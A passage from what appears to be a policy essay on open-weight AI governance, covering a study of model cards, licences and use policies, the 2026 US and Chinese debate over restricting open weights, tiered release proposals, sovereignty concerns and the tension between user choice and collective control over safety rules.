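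Nearly all the models (498) had a card, and 425 had an explicit licence, but only 376 had any fields specifically about safety and only 106 had a use policy. The researchers did not count Alibaba's use policy for its Qwen models, which make up 19.2 percent of the sample, because neither the cards nor the licences refer to it. Counting it would raise the share of models with a policy from 21.2 to about 40 percent. Leaving it out is reasonable, since a policy that users never see is unlikely to guide them.

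Information security was the most common safety topic, appearing in 288 cards, while harmful bias appeared in 183. Some developers, including Meta and Google, used many more of the search terms than others. Downloads explained less than 1 percent of the variation, so widespread use doesn't seem to lead developers to document a model better.

Counting terms is a crude method, because the word "bias" appears both in a card with the sentence "we have not tested for bias" and in one with a detailed bias study. The counts therefore probably overstate how much useful information the cards contain.

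Chae and colleagues also read the cards for content, and their main criticisms don't depend on the counts. Many developers warn in their cards that a model may produce harmful content, but don't say how they tested it, which failures they found or which attacks broke the safeguards. Developers also rarely disclose in a standard way which other models shaped theirs. Ai2's papers show that GPT-4o wrote many of Tülu 3's refusals, but users of most models can't tell whose standard for refusals their model follows.

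Apache 2.0 and similar permissive licences cover 61.4 percent of the sample. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights to use, modify and share, and does not allow a separate policy to take some of those rights away. Apertus combines Apache 2.0 with such a policy. Its acceptance step makes it easier to show that users agreed to the policy, but a person who gets Apertus from another user may never have seen it.

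The researchers propose joining the three documents:

| Document | Its job | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Inform users | Name the models and synthetic data behind the model, who shaped its safety tuning, and how it performed in safety tests |
| Use policy | State what users shouldn't do | Use standard templates |
| Licence | Make the rules binding | Write licences for open-weight models that include the use policy |

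A standard licence template would help a small company that wants to know what it may do with a model and what risks it takes on. It would do less about deliberate misuse, because the developer still couldn't see how people use the model on their own computers. The researchers note the criticism that private companies set these rules on their own. A template would make the rules more consistent, but the people affected would gain power only if they helped write it. BigScience's volunteers showed that a group outside a company's legal department can draft such terms.

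### The 2026 debate on restricting open weights

In July 2026, officials in the United States and China were considering limits on open-weight models. According to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a coding leaderboard. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* lists trade block-lists, security warnings and an executive order aimed at open models among the American measures reportedly under discussion.

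Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other companies responded with the letter of 24 July, arguing that open weights increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. Nvidia also stands to gain because it sells the chips that people use to run such models. Anthropic sells closed models and had faced accusations of wanting a ban to protect its business, but it denied ever advocating one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. According to SiliconANGLE, Amodei preferred export controls on chips, action against large-scale copying of closed models' abilities, and safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed.

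Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, ask what a ban on certain models would look like, whether a government could implement it and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. Whether a government could implement a ban depends largely on its form. The government could forbid companies to use the models, websites to host them or developers to publish them. It could check large companies fairly easily, but it couldn't realistically search every laptop for a copy of Kimi K3.

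American law would also limit a ban on publishing. It is unclear whether weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. Thorlin (2026) writes in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open weights. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work if applied at the right chokepoints.

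### Tiered release

Tiered release is a compromise between publishing everything and banning publication. *Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes that developers publish a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks. Less capable models could stay open, and developers would restrict or withhold more dangerous ones. At present, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

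China's government is moving towards tiered rules for releasing open-weight models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes three levels. Developers could release basic models freely, advanced models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside the country.

There is a good case for tiers because models differ so much in risk. A rule strict enough for a model that could help design a virus would be far too strict for one of Ai2's small Olmicro models. But someone has to set the thresholds, and the tests may be poor. CNAS, an American security think tank, warns that officials without reliable measures of danger will make mistakes, and that a model cleared under a badly set threshold will spread around the world. Tiers also give a lot of power to whoever assigns them. A government could call a model a security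 risk because it answers questions about a massacre, so the reasons for each decision would need to be public and open to challenge.

### The sovereignty objection

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would apply to models that contain restricted technology and are deployed abroad, but not to access through an online service, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri treats the draft as a possible turn away from Beijing's long support for open weights.

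The exemption matters a lot to other countries. A foreign hospital could still pay to send questions to a Chinese company's computers, but it might not get the newest weights to run on its own computers. The company or the Chinese government could then cut off its access. CNAS (2026) noted in April that avoiding this dependence is a large part of why governments want open weights.

US export controls have had a similar effect. Lawfare reports that the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable 5, the first time it had applied them to a model rather than to chips, and later reversed the decision. The day after the controls, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model and advertised that any business could run it on its own hardware. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model.

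This kind of independence has limits. Rio built its model on Alibaba's Qwen, so it relies on another developer's pretraining, as SEA-LION's team does. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) argues that China gives models away to sell the technology around them and benefit from the resulting dependence. If Alibaba stopped publishing models, Rio could keep its current one but would need another base for the next.

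Countries could reduce this risk by building models together. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* discusses a "third stack" of open models and varied hardware for middle powers, which would work only if they agreed on common standards and pooled their purchasing. Fully open models such as Apertus would be a natural starting point, because other countries could continue the work if the Swiss stopped. A government that depends on open weights would object to a ban partly because the US or Chinese government would be deciding which models people elsewhere can own, and those people can't vote in either country.

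### More choice for users or less collective control?

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes the case that open weights are the only form of AI users really own, since people can use closed models only under the rules of the companies that provide them. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, argues that open weights allow activists to fight authoritarian governments. An activist who runs a model on a laptop doesn't have to trust a company with sensitive questions, and no official can order a company to close the activist's account.

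Astral Codex Ten also gives the opposing view, that open weights make gatekeeping impossible and so help criminals. Open weights also mean that even if the public agreed on rules for a model after long discussion, any user could remove them in an afternoon.

The strength of the argument for collective control depends on who bears the consequences when someone modifies a model. The argument is weak if someone retrains Apertus to favour radical political change over gradual reform, because the main effect is on the person who chose to use that version, and the freedom to do so seems worth protecting. It is strong if someone removes the safeguards to attack a hospital's computers, because the patients had no choice.

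Users who change a model's rules take no power from the public if the public had no say in those rules. Meta wrote Llama's refusal rules alone, so a user who changes them overrides only Meta. But Swiss residents endorsed the charter behind Apertus, so removing its rules on preventing harm would go against a view they had expressed.

Wider choice isn't equally available to everyone. Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open can run at home, but this takes two top-end Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. Most people will use a version hosted by a company that chooses the safety tuning and filters. They can choose between hosts, which is useful, but few can set the rules themselves.

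If the public wants limits on the most dangerous uses to apply to everyone, it has to act before the weights come out. The Apertus team could let a panel of residents and security experts delay version 2.0, with access to the test results and a deadline for its decision. A delay of a few weeks would do users little harm, and the panel could still agree to publish afterwards.
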